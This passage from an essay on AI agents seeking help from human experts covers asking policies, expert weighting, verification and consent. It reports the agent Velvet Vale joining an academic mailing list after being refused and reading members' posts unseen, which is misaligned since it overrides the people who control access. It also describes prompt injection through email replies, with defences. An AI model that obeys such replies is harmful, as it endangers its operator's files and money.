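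Even so, the robot asked for help at least once in 92 percent of the sorting trials. That is acceptable when the person is standing at the table and wants the food sorted. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the later options on its list, the method kept its target success rate by asking for more help. The guarantee therefore still holds with a weaker model, but the helper spends more time. It also assumes that the person "faithfully" helps whenever the robot asks, but 98 percent of the experts in the worked example do not.

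### Missed support

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, address agents directly. "Support" in their paper covers human advice, extra evidence and tools such as a database. They define the *missed-support error* as the probability that the agent acts alone, given that support would have materially improved its output:

P(acts alone | support would have helped).

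The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen limit. Unnecessary questions do not count towards the error. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that support will help exceeds a threshold.

An agent can be unsure and still gain nothing from asking. In one medical task, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, got 37.4 percent of diagnoses right from the initial symptoms and 36.9 percent after seeing further findings and laboratory results. It had good reason to be unsure, since most of its diagnoses were wrong, but on average the extra information didn't help.

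An agent can learn whether support would have helped only by getting it. The method therefore puts a separate program around the agent that scores each case for how likely support is to help. The program always asks when the score is above a threshold, and it asks at random in a small share of the other cases, usually 10 percent. It lowers the threshold when one of these random questions proves useful, and raises it slightly when a question that scored above the threshold proves useful. It also improves its scoring as answers come in.

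Kiyani and colleagues tested three models on four tasks: diagnosis, questions about data tables, household plans and competition mathematics. The support came from the datasets, from database queries or, in mathematics, from hints from another AI model. No human expert took part. They also let each model decide for itself when to ask, and some of those results follow. The last column is 100 percent minus the missed-support error.

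| Model and task | Cases where support would have helped | Cases where the model asked | Share of the helpful cases in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, household plans | 61.4% | 48.6% | 53.7% |

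If a model asked at random, the last two columns would be equal. They are nearly equal for Gemini on diagnosis and Qwen on mathematics, so these models did about as well as they would have by asking at random. GPT-4o-mini on diagnosis did best of the twelve combinations, but it was only about a third more likely to ask when support would help than it was in general. In mathematics, Gemini asked about 18 questions for each one that helped.

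The wording of the test explains part of that last result. The instructions for the mathematics task included the line, "If there is any doubt about your work, it is worth asking." All three models were also old by the end of 2026, so newer ones may judge better.

The most reliable version of the surrounding program learned from the text of the question which kinds of cases benefit from support. At the same missed-support error, it asked less often than the model alone in all twelve combinations. A version that relied on the model's stated confidence was erratic and sometimes asked more often than the model alone.

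The method suits an expert on call much better than a stranger. If the program got support by emailing strangers, the random questions would be emails that it predicted would be useless. At a 2 percent reply rate, it would also need roughly fifty times as many cases to give the same guarantee, because it would learn only from the emails that got a reply.

### Do agents ask too rarely or too often?

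Most tests from 2025 and 2026 found that models asked too rarely, though the results depend heavily on who answers and what the instructions say. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' control over decisions, the models averaged 24.2 percent for asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10 percent, while the newest at the time, including GPT-5, scored between 62 and 81 percent, so models were already guessing less in simple conversations.

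It was still strong in longer tasks. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. In one, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop had to be to count as quick. The agent could ask another language model, playing a colleague, which gave a missing fact only if a question addressed it.

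Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information, but 39.3 percent when it had to notice gaps and ask about them. It found 61 percent of the gaps, and 54 percent of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent because it found only 14 percent of the gaps. An agent needed every missing piece to pass, so the drop in scores overstates the failure to ask. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, and it got better at both asking and finishing tasks, which suggests that models can be trained to ask for missing information.

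Later models have not solved the problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave incomplete instructions to agents that operate a computer, and the agents asked too few questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and no other model in more than 5 percent. Most of the questions were also wasted. Of the 609 that the models asked in total, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and only 24 percent were about something the user had left out.

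Changing an agent's instructions mostly trades unnecessary questions for missed ones, or the reverse. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents tasks that lacked a necessary detail, along with complete versions of the same kind of task. Permissive instructions led the agents to ask about many complete tasks. When told to be cautious about asking, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing measure of success and chose one without mentioning it. When the unclear part was what to predict, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94 percent of the unclear tasks and none of the complete ones, so good judgement is possible at least in narrow cases. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared models with human annotators on 156 scenarios about whether to act or check first. A more structured prompt changed how often the models acted but did not bring them closer to the annotators' majority view.

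Agents look somewhat better in actual use than in the tests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data shows that on complex tasks its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. This comparison does not show whether it asks at the right moments.

The clearest evidence that models ask too often comes from *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Models could answer multiple-choice questions themselves or use an expert's answer for a fee in points. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. At the highest fee, 1.5 points or more, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5, so a wrong guess always scored higher. All seven models still consulted the expert,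 at rates from 20.8 to 94.1 percent.

The models also hardly responded to the expert's quality. When consultation was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60 to 95 percent, the rate of asking should have risen by at least 42 percentage points, but it rose by at most 5.6 and fell in four models. These models were fairly small, but a wider run of 46 models included GPT-6 Sol and other large ones. In that run, 16 models consulted the expert more than half the time at the highest cost.

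Trouble with arithmetic does not fully explain the failure, because the models could read and compare the numbers. When You and colleagues gave them accuracy and cost figures in a purely numerical task, they chose the better action only 58.5 to 69.0 percent of the time. When the prompt stated each action's expected score, they chose it 83.4 to 99.7 percent of the time. Models may have learned that consulting an expert is responsible, and may do it without weighing the downside. If so, telling an agent that every letter takes two minutes of its recipient's time will probably not stop it from sending bad ones.

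These findings are compatible. Agents often fail to notice that they lack information that only their user has, and they also consult an expert too readily when a prompt presents one as an option. An agent with a mailbox and a list of academic addresses is closer to the second situation.

### Asking compared with guessing

When an agent guesses a missing detail, the result usually looks finished, and nobody discovers the error until it has done damage. Asking at least makes the agent's doubt visible. In the worked example, an agent working alone acts on a false claim 30 percent of the time. With the expert's answer, that falls to 3 percent, but the agent ignores a true claim in 7 percent of cases. This trade-off strongly favors asking when mistakes are irreversible.

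A more theoretical argument comes from the *assistance game*, in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's wishes without knowing at first what they are, so it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this idea. The assistant generates several interpretations of what the user might mean, simulates the answer to a possible question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

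On a household planning task, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also scored around six percentage points higher than one that always asked. When users could easily correct a finished answer, it often acted first and waited for the correction. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked less as they reasoned for longer, so more reasoning does not by itself make a model more likely to ask.

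All this supports asking the user more strongly than it supports writing to a stranger. A stranger may know more about drug interactions but cannot say what the user meant by "quick", so an agent that emails an expert before checking with its user has often asked the wrong person.

The comparison also leaves out what the agent does if nobody replies. With a 2 percent reply rate, an agent that writes a letter and then goes ahead anyway acts on a false claim in 29.5 percent of cases, hardly better than if it had not written. If it acts only on an endorsement, the figure falls to 0.06 percent. Nearly all the added safety comes from not acting when nobody replies. This gives up most of the expected gain of 10 from acting, but it takes nobody else's time. To be safe, an agent should therefore decide what it will do without an answer before it writes to anyone.

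The more general objection is that the methods above assume that the expert is willing to help and that the agent knows how much of a burden each request is. Mozannar and Sontag assume "query access to an expert" whose decisions they can sample. Ren and colleagues assume faithful help. In the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user always answers questions and sets a penalty for asking, which the agent knows. Kiyani and colleagues count how often the agent asks and treat every request as equally burdensome. These assumptions are reasonable for a colleague or a user, but a stranger has not agreed to any terms, usually does not answer, and gains nothing if the task succeeds.

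I think the objection defeats the direct use of these methods on strangers but leaves the value-of-information rule standing.

An agent knows s, the cost of sending a letter, and can estimate V, the value of an answer, as in the worked example. It can estimate r, the chance of a reply, from its own sent mail. It can't observe w or d, the time the recipient spends writing a reply and reading the letter, but its operator could enter a cautious standard figure, such as two minutes of a professional's time for reading and twenty for replying. However, the operator has little motive to count this time against the agent, because it doesn't pay for it.

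A program outside the model should do the calculation. You et al. tested this in a separate task with an expert model, where they kept all the answers fixed and used a simple expected-score rule to choose between them. The rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. A cruder rule that used only each model's average accuracy did about as well, so the program can be simple.

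The reply rate also depends on how many emails other agents send. Jeff Sebo left all his emails from iLands agents unanswered, partly because there were so many. Each email makes the next one less likely to get an answer, even if the next one is about something important, so an agent that relies on last month's reply rate will overestimate the value of writing.

Asking an expert who has agreed in advance to answer questions for a stated fee avoids most of these difficulties, because the agent knows the price and is likely to get a reply. In the worked example, the agent could pay such an expert up to 47 and be no worse off than if it had acted alone.

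## Choosing experts and weighing what they say

The agent in the worked example knew that its expert was right 90 percent of the time. An agent that writes to a stranger doesn't know how often that person is right, but it can still have good reason to rely on the answer if the person has a record of being right about similar questions, or if the agent can check the answer.

When an agent emails an expert it doesn't know, it seldom has a record of how accurate that expert has been, and professional standing is a poor substitute. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 studies in which established specialists answered questions from their own fields and gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the truth. For 233 of the 320 experts, the true values fitted the stated ranges so badly that a standard statistical test rejected the ranges. These experts may still have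 known more than anyone else about their subjects, but most of them misjudged how sure to be. An agent also needs to know how sure an expert should be, so that it can decide how much weight to give an answer.

Checking the answer is more promising, because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a reference to an old theorem or a mistake in a formula. If a researcher answers one of ColonistOne's letters by naming a paper, the agent can read the paper, and the researcher's general reliability hardly matters. The agent has nothing to check if a doctor writes only "I'd believe the second trial". So a cold email can produce a trusted opinion, but mostly when the question allows an answer that the agent can check.

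### How people elicit expert judgement

Engineers and scientists often need judgements that nobody can check in time, and they have developed structured procedures, known as *expert elicitation*, for obtaining and combining them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt at a standard procedure in a 1975 study of reactor safety. The study found large differences between experts, which raised the problem of whom to believe.

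The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works in rounds. Each expert privately gives an estimate and their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to the most senior person, but they can still converge on a wrong answer.

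*Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) recommends the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to ecologists who have to make decisions with missing or poor data. Each expert looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them, mainly to find out whether they understood the question the same way and whether anyone has evidence the others lack. Each expert then revises their estimates privately, and the organiser combines the results mathematically rather than seeking consensus.

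Neither procedure by itself shows which expert deserves more weight. Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they answer test questions, also called seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their answers don't predict how well they judge their own subject.

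For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a value the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. The model then computes two scores.

*Calibration* measures whether true values fall inside an expert's ranges as often as the expert implied. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten questions, about one true value should fall outside them. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the chance that three or more fall outside is 0.07, four or more 0.01, and five or more 0.002. The model's actual score is a similar probability that also accounts for how many true values fall above and below the expert's medians.

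*Informativeness* measures how narrow the ranges are. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they say almost nothing.

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration × informativeness,

or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 1.0 for informativeness, and another scores 0.05 and 2.0. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The second expert's ranges are roughly half as wide, but this does not make up for how often they miss. If the cutoff is above 0.05, the first expert gets all the weight. To choose the cutoff, the analyst scores each possible combination as if it were another expert and keeps the best one.

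Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that used nine specialists. The specialists' calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and the one who gave the narrowest ranges had the lowest score. Only two received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally.

An agent could hardly run such a study by cold email. The nine specialists answered 13 test questions and 41 real ones. At ColonistOne's reply rate of 2.8 percent, an agent would need to send about 320 emails to get nine replies, and everyone who replied would also have to agree to answer 54 questions.

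### Does weighting work?

In early tests, Cooke's method, which weights experts by calibration times informativeness, outscored equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that these tests favoured Cooke's method because they scored the results with the same formula, and on the same questions, used to set the weights.

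Later tests used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Weighted combinations scored better than equal-weight ones in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts, and weighting scored better in 42 of them. However, the scores still came from Cooke's own formula. The weighted combinations were slightly worse on calibration alone (0.43 against 0.54), and scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

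Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's central estimate was from the truth, a measure the formula does not use. The usual approach, a plain average of the experts' medians, was typically 1.65 times as far off as the weighted combination, but the researchers apparently set and tested the weights on the same questions. The plain average was also 1.46 times as far off as an equal-weight combination of the experts' full probability distributions. This result is more secure because the equal-weight combination uses no test questions, so neither objection applies to it.

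Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that extreme guesses are so common that adding people to a plain average makes it worse, though adding people helps when they give probability distributions. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

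An agent can use this finding without testing anyone if it asks for a range as well as a best guess. It should not average the ends of different experts' ranges. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. Giving each expert's distribution half the weight keeps both possibilities open.

The case for checking experts' records also depends on whether skill lasts. If experts differed only by chance, shuffling their answers among the members of a panel would produce differences as large as the real ones. Cooke and colleagues did this and found that the probability of chance producing such large differences was between one in a million and one in a trillion.

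Cooke invented the model and co-wrote much of the favourable evidence, although the data are public. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that Bolger and Rowe pointed out that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the public performance data. His complaint about their evidence is fair, but a weight based on ten questions is still a rough estimate.

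The test questions may also be related to one another. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that if several questions are about the same indicator in different regions, a single surprise can count against an expert many times. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the 233 experts who failed in Colson and Cooke's review may therefore have been better calibrated than their scores indicated.

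Despite these criticisms, reputation is still a poor measure of skill. Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by scientific citations can make their combined judgments very poorly calibrated. In a review of six panels, experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications but not with performance.

### Why a tenth opinion adds little

Experts in a field read the same journals and learned from the same teachers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ² and that any two experts' errors have correlation r. The average of n opinions then has variance

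σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent opinions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth. The denominator is a case of what survey statisticians call Kish's design effect, which Calleo uses for related test questions.

| Opinions received | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 | Worth at r = 0.9 |
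|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their opinions together are worth at most 1/r independent opinions, however many experts reply. At r = 0.5, ten opinions are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and the tenth adds less than 0.02. At a 2 percent reply rate, getting that tenth opinion takes an average of 50 more letters.

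Four experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 3.1 independent opinions, more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.5. So an agent gains much more from finding people who would be wrong for different reasons than from finding more people. On the drug question, it might write to an author of each conflicting review and to a hospital pharmacist who sees patients on both drugs. An agent that picks recipients by searching for similar papers will tend to choose people who would be wrong for the same reasons, because similar papers often share data, methods and authors.

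The formula assumes all the experts are equally reliable, and an agent cannot measure r from a single question. If five experts agree, they may all be right or may all have relied on the same flawed trial. The simplest way to tell is to ask each expert what evidence they used.

### Who writes back

People who answer an unsolicited letter differ from those who don't. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 researchers about a claim that 30 percent of them accept. If 6 percent of those who accept it reply, but only 2 percent of those who reject it do, the agent receives 18 endorsements and 14 rejections. The claim then seems to have 56 percent support, although most of the field rejects it. Writing to 10,000 people would give the same wrong figure and make it look more precise.

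*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites an average response rate of about 44 percent for online surveys as one of the difficulties of surveying security staff. ColonistOne's response rate was much lower, at about 2.8 percent (60 of about 2,150 recipients). Even if all 60 had held the same view, the share of recipients who held it could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 100 percent.

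This problem affects a single letter to one well-chosen person less. In the worked example, an endorsement raises the probability that the claim is right from 70 to 95 percent. The result is still 95 percent if people who endorse claims are three times as likely to reply as people who reject them, because an endorser's chance of replying doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The problem arises when an agent collects many replies and ignores the people who didn't reply.

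Even a single reply can mislead if experts who answer strangers are less accurate than their colleagues. They may be, since the most careful specialists may also be the busiest, though enthusiasm for a subject could make people both more accurate and more likely to reply. If those who reply are right 70 percent of the time instead of 90, an endorsement raises the claim's probability only to 84 percent, and the expert's answer is worth 21 instead of 47.

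When the agent can check an answer, differences in who replies may even help. A researcher who recognises a known result in the agent's letter has more reason to reply than one who doesn't, and one correct reference is enough to show that the result is known. For any other question, the agent should record how many people it asked, how many answered and how it chose them. This record makes it harder to hide opinion shopping, the practice of asking many advisers and reporting only the favourable answers.

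### Finding experts, and missing them

An agent usually starts its search for experts with documents it has already read. A scientific paper lists its authors and an email address for at least one of them, but that person may be the head of the laboratory rather than the person who did the analysis. The address may also stop working when its owner changes jobs. Citation counts are the easiest way to rank candidates, but they favour older researchers, large fields and work in English. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

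This kind of search misses people who know a subject from practice and publish little. The Great Lakes panel included consultants and government scientists as well as academics, and its organisers found them through both the literature and recommendations from senior researchers. In computer security, analysts who watch company networks for attacks hold much of the relevant knowledge. Giarimpampa and colleagues describe these analysts as overworked and bound by confidentiality. Even through professional contacts, the researchers could recruit only six people, and an agent writing on behalf of a stranger would probably recruit fewer.

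Agents that rely on citation rankings also end up contacting the same few people. A recipient can help with little effort by suggesting a colleague, although the colleague has not agreed to be contacted either.

An agent would do better to look for experts with a public record: dated predictions, findings that other groups have replicated, or past errors they corrected. Many specialists have no such record on the question at hand. The agent should then choose those whose work bears most closely on the question, and give only modest weight to answers it can't check.

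### Confirming who replied

The sender of an email supplies the text in its "From" line, so that line alone doesn't prove who sent the message. Most large mail systems add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, which the receiving system can check against a key published by the sender's domain. If the signature is valid and matches the domain in the "From" line, the message came through that domain's mail system. This is fairly good evidence that a message from a university address was sent by somebody with an account there, but for a free webmail address it shows only that somebody opened an account in the expert's name.

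The agent should get an expert's address from the university's staff page, never from the reply. It should also check that the reply quotes a random code from the original letter, which a forger who hasn't seen the letter can't guess. The code is useless if the agent publishes its correspondence, as some agents do in their logs. When a mistake would be serious, a person working for the operator can telephone the department.

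These checks identify the account but not who wrote the message. The expert's assistant or someone who stole the password may have written it, or the expert may have had a language model draft the answer. If that model is similar to the agent's own, the agent will mistake any agreement for independent support.

The agent should save the answer to its memory with its source, for example "On 3 October, a message from this address said that the warning is out of date." Unlike "The warning is out of date", this record remains accurate even if the message was forged.

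### Replies as evidence, not instructions

An agent's harness puts incoming emails into the same text as the operator's instructions. The model has learned to give instructions priority over other material, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will. Someone can therefore send a reply that looks like an expert opinion but tells the agent to forward its files or pay an invoice. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. When an agent emails two thousand strangers, they all learn that it reads email, and any of them could try this.

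Following an expert's instructions can cause harm even when the expert means well. A statistician might write, "Delete the first dataset and run it again," without knowing whether the agent has another copy. This is advice about the analysis, and permission to delete anything has to come from the operator. Confirming the statistician's identity doesn't change this, because expertise in a subject doesn't give someone authority over another person's computer.

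An operator can limit the damage from a malicious reply by having a separate model, with no tools, read each reply and fill in a short form with the expert's position, the range, the reasons and any references. The main agent sees only the form. An attacker could still hide instructions in the reasons, so a person needs to approve actions such as payments and deletions whatever the form contains. The agent should also look up a recommended paper by its title instead of opening the link in the email.

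However, if an expert asks the agent to stop writing to them, the agent should comply. The operator should make this a standing rule, so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to obey a stranger.

### Simulated experts

A language model can also play the expert, so that no person has to spend time answering. *Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz, tests this more thoroughly than most other work. In its Delphi study, five copies of a model act as the experts, each prompted with a different professional background, and another copy acts as the facilitator.

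Lorenz and Fritz first asked these panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, where the true rates were known. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, a much smaller error than that of simply averaging the other agents' results. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the panels' predictions were no better than noise on two of the three benchmarks. The predictions therefore relied heavily on the models' prior knowledge of the named systems, which would help less with questions about obscure or new subjects.

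They then repeated three studies of human experts using simulated panels. One study asked how likely it was that an attacker with AI help could develop working malware. Its two human panels differed by 16.6 points, and GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one of them. The simulated panels stayed close to the human medians near known baselines but diverged on more distant questions. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming, the simulated median was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for a human panel. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since the human experts were very unsure too.

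The members of a simulated panel vary much less than their job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they saw one another's arguments. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. On a question about ransom payments, four of the five members of each panel misread the quantity in the same way. Agreement within a panel is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is.

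*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as a panel of virtual experts with 40 different roles, and counted this diversity as an advantage. If the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, their 50 opinions would be worth 1.1 independent ones.

Giarimpampa and colleagues reached a more negative verdict than Lorenz and Fritz. They gave six models the same survey that six security professionals had answered, with matching personas. Each model answered consistently, but the models clustered around middle answers and disagreed less than the professionals did. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that models are useful for trying out a survey but "not for replacing expert elicitation". The comparison group was small and the models were old, but Lorenz and Fritz found the same narrow spread in newer ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk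 Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, takes the middle position that human specialists give the most valid judgements but are scarce, and that simulated ones could supplement or perhaps replace them within a structured process.

Cooke's method suits models better than strangers in one respect, because a model will answer any number of test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used it to weight the answers of a panel of different models. A majority vote did about as well when all the models were good. Weighting helped most when the panel included unreliable models, and it did not need many test questions.

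Simulated experts could already replace many of the letters that agents send. If a question asks for an estimate from published evidence, an agent should first put it to several models from different developers and weight their answers by how well they do on test questions. Models can't replace a person who has unpublished data, has handled the equipment or remembers why an experiment failed. It is still worth testing the question on models before writing to such a person, because fixing wording that they misread makes the expert less likely to spend twenty minutes answering the wrong question. When Lorenz and Fritz saw how their simulated panels had misread the ransom question, they reworded it, and the GPT-5.1 panel's answers came within 6 percent of the human median.

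## What the contacted expert consents to

A specialist who answers an agent's email has agreed to something, but the reply seldom shows how much. An expert can agree to any of these four things and refuse the others:

1. *Contact*: a stranger may write to the expert with a question.
2. *Dealing with an AI*: the expert accepts a machine as the correspondent.
3. *Use of the answer*: the sender may store, quote or publish it.
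4. *Research*: somebody may study the expert, as well as read what the expert wrote.

Suppose a pharmacologist answers the question about combining two drugs with a paragraph on why she trusts the second trial. She evidently didn't mind being asked this time, but her reply doesn't show what else she agreed to. She may not know that an AI sent the email, either because she missed the line saying so or because there wasn't one. She probably expects the sender to act on her answer, but perhaps not to publish it under her name in a public log. If the operator is also measuring how often pharmacologists answer machines and hasn't told her, she doesn't know there is a study she could refuse to join.

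In research ethics, consent counts only if it is informed, meaning the person knew the facts that mattered to the decision. An expert's reply to an email meets this standard if the expert would still have replied after learning who was writing, why, and what would happen to the answer. The sender usually can't know this in advance, which is the main reason to tell the expert these things at the start.

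### Velvet Vale and the internet researchers

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) runs a mailing list, Air-L, with more than 7,500 subscribers. On 15 October 2026, a new subscriber, Velvet Vale, introduced itself to the list as "an AI identity" subject to human oversight (Velvet Vale, 2026, *Introduction*). It said it had been reading the list for several weeks and asked whether an openly identified AI could contribute to an intellectual community, and under what standards. It said it would stop posting if members did not want it there.

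The message said that Velvet Vale had told the list's owner it was an AI agent when it asked about joining, but left out the owner's answer. Kettemann writes in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, a commentary for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, that AoIR turned the agent away in early September and that the agent then subscribed through the automated sign-up. Infobae's *Un agente de IA entró sin permiso a un foro de expertos* (2026) dates the refusal to months before October. AoIR tells applicants on its *Mailing List* page that it reviews applications before confirming them, so either nobody reviewed this one or the reviewer did not recognise the name.

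Julian Hopkins, a learning technologist at the University of Glasgow, replied after ten minutes. He wanted the person behind the agent to introduce it as an experiment and explain the research, so that members could make an informed choice. Eight minutes later Alex Hanna wrote that she did not consent to an AI agent "ingesting the messages on this list". Dozens of members repeated the phrase "I do not consent". Some asked for proof of approval by an ethics committee. One member searched for the agent's creator, found nothing and left the list. She did not want to be part of an experiment without knowing it, and she feared that somebody would keep her old messages for another purpose. AoIR removed the account about an hour after it introduced itself, and members sent more than 100 replies within two days.

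A member then emailed the agent to ask who ran it and got the name Kevin Quinn, who lives in Oklahoma and has no academic background. On 17 October Quinn emailed some of the list's members to offer answers, and AoIR asked him to stop that too. Huxiu reports that he said he had made Velvet Vale for company and had never directly told it to defy the moderators. He said he felt no guilt, because an agent with bad intentions would not have admitted to being AI. Heute's *KI sorgt für Aufruhr bei 7.500 Forschern* adds that he found it very funny that academics, whose own work depends on research, had reacted so strongly.

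If Quinn's account is true, it answers Hopkins better than Hanna. On that account there was no study, so the list's members were not research subjects and Quinn needed no ethics approval. Infobae reports that Wired confirmed one member's guess that an ordinary person had made the agent and told it to follow academic discussions of AI. Quinn's point about honesty also has some force, since nobody on the list took Velvet Vale for a person after 15 October. But it had read members' messages without their knowledge for several weeks before that, and its later honesty did not change AoIR's refusal.

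AoIR's president, Sarah T. Roberts, wrote to members on 19 October. She held Quinn responsible for what his agent did, whatever he had told it. She also reminded members worried about privacy that the list and its archive are public. She had no doubt that her own messages were already in training data, mostly without her consent, and she offered to organise a formal discussion of what consent now means. AoIR bars AI agents from the list. Infobae describes this as a new policy, and Huxiu as a ban that already existed.

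Roberts's point about the public archive is easy to overstate. Heute, which relied on another outlet's summary of Wired's report, claims that members agreed to any use of their posts when they joined. The passage on public posting in AoIR's *Mailing List Rules and Etiquette* warns that messages go into a public archive and can easily travel beyond the people they were meant for, but it contains no such agreement. Warning members that their posts may spread does not give others permission to use them. Kettemann similarly argues that public access to a conversation has never meant consent to every use of it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gives a reason in her theory of *contextual integrity*: people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and moving it into another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret.

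Still, the list's members had tolerated a lot of automated reading. Programs that collect training data can copy the archive at any time. The day before Velvet Vale's introduction, a vendor had used the list to offer a licensed collection of old messages from Usenet, an early system of internet forums. Kettemann attributes the different reaction to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about machines that seem almost human. A simpler explanation is that by asking politely in a letter, Velvet Vale gave people a chance to refuse, which data-collecting programs don't do, and many refused.

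The agent's clearest wrong was to join after a refusal. Kettemann also sees the ethical breach there, and adds that Velvet Vale then made a show of respecting the community's right to choose its members. He also gives the best argument for the other side, which is that excluding agents that identify themselves may reward those that hide. Velvet Vale said it was an agent in September and was refused. If it had applied under an ordinary human name and never posted, it might still be reading the community's posts.

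### Finding out late that the sender is an AI

Julien Danjou, who works on software development tools, did not know at first that an AI agent had emailed him. *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes a message from "Elif", who had read his posts about code review and was building a tool that scores proposed changes to a program. Danjou found the pitch thoughtful and asked how many customers Elif had. Elif replied that it had none, then added, "I'm an AI agent, not a person pretending to be one", and named its operator, Lee, an AI researcher in Arizona who had given it a small budget and told it to build something useful.

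Danjou thought Elif was a person when he wrote his first reply. After learning that Elif was an AI, he chose to continue, found the conversation more useful than most cold emails from people, and told Elif to write again in a few weeks. So he did consent to dealing with an AI, but only after he had already replied once. Elif was selling something, but a request for an opinion could easily unfold in the same order, and another recipient might have felt tricked after spending time on a reply. Danjou also considered that Elif's honesty might be a sales technique and that 500 other people might have received a similar pitch that day.

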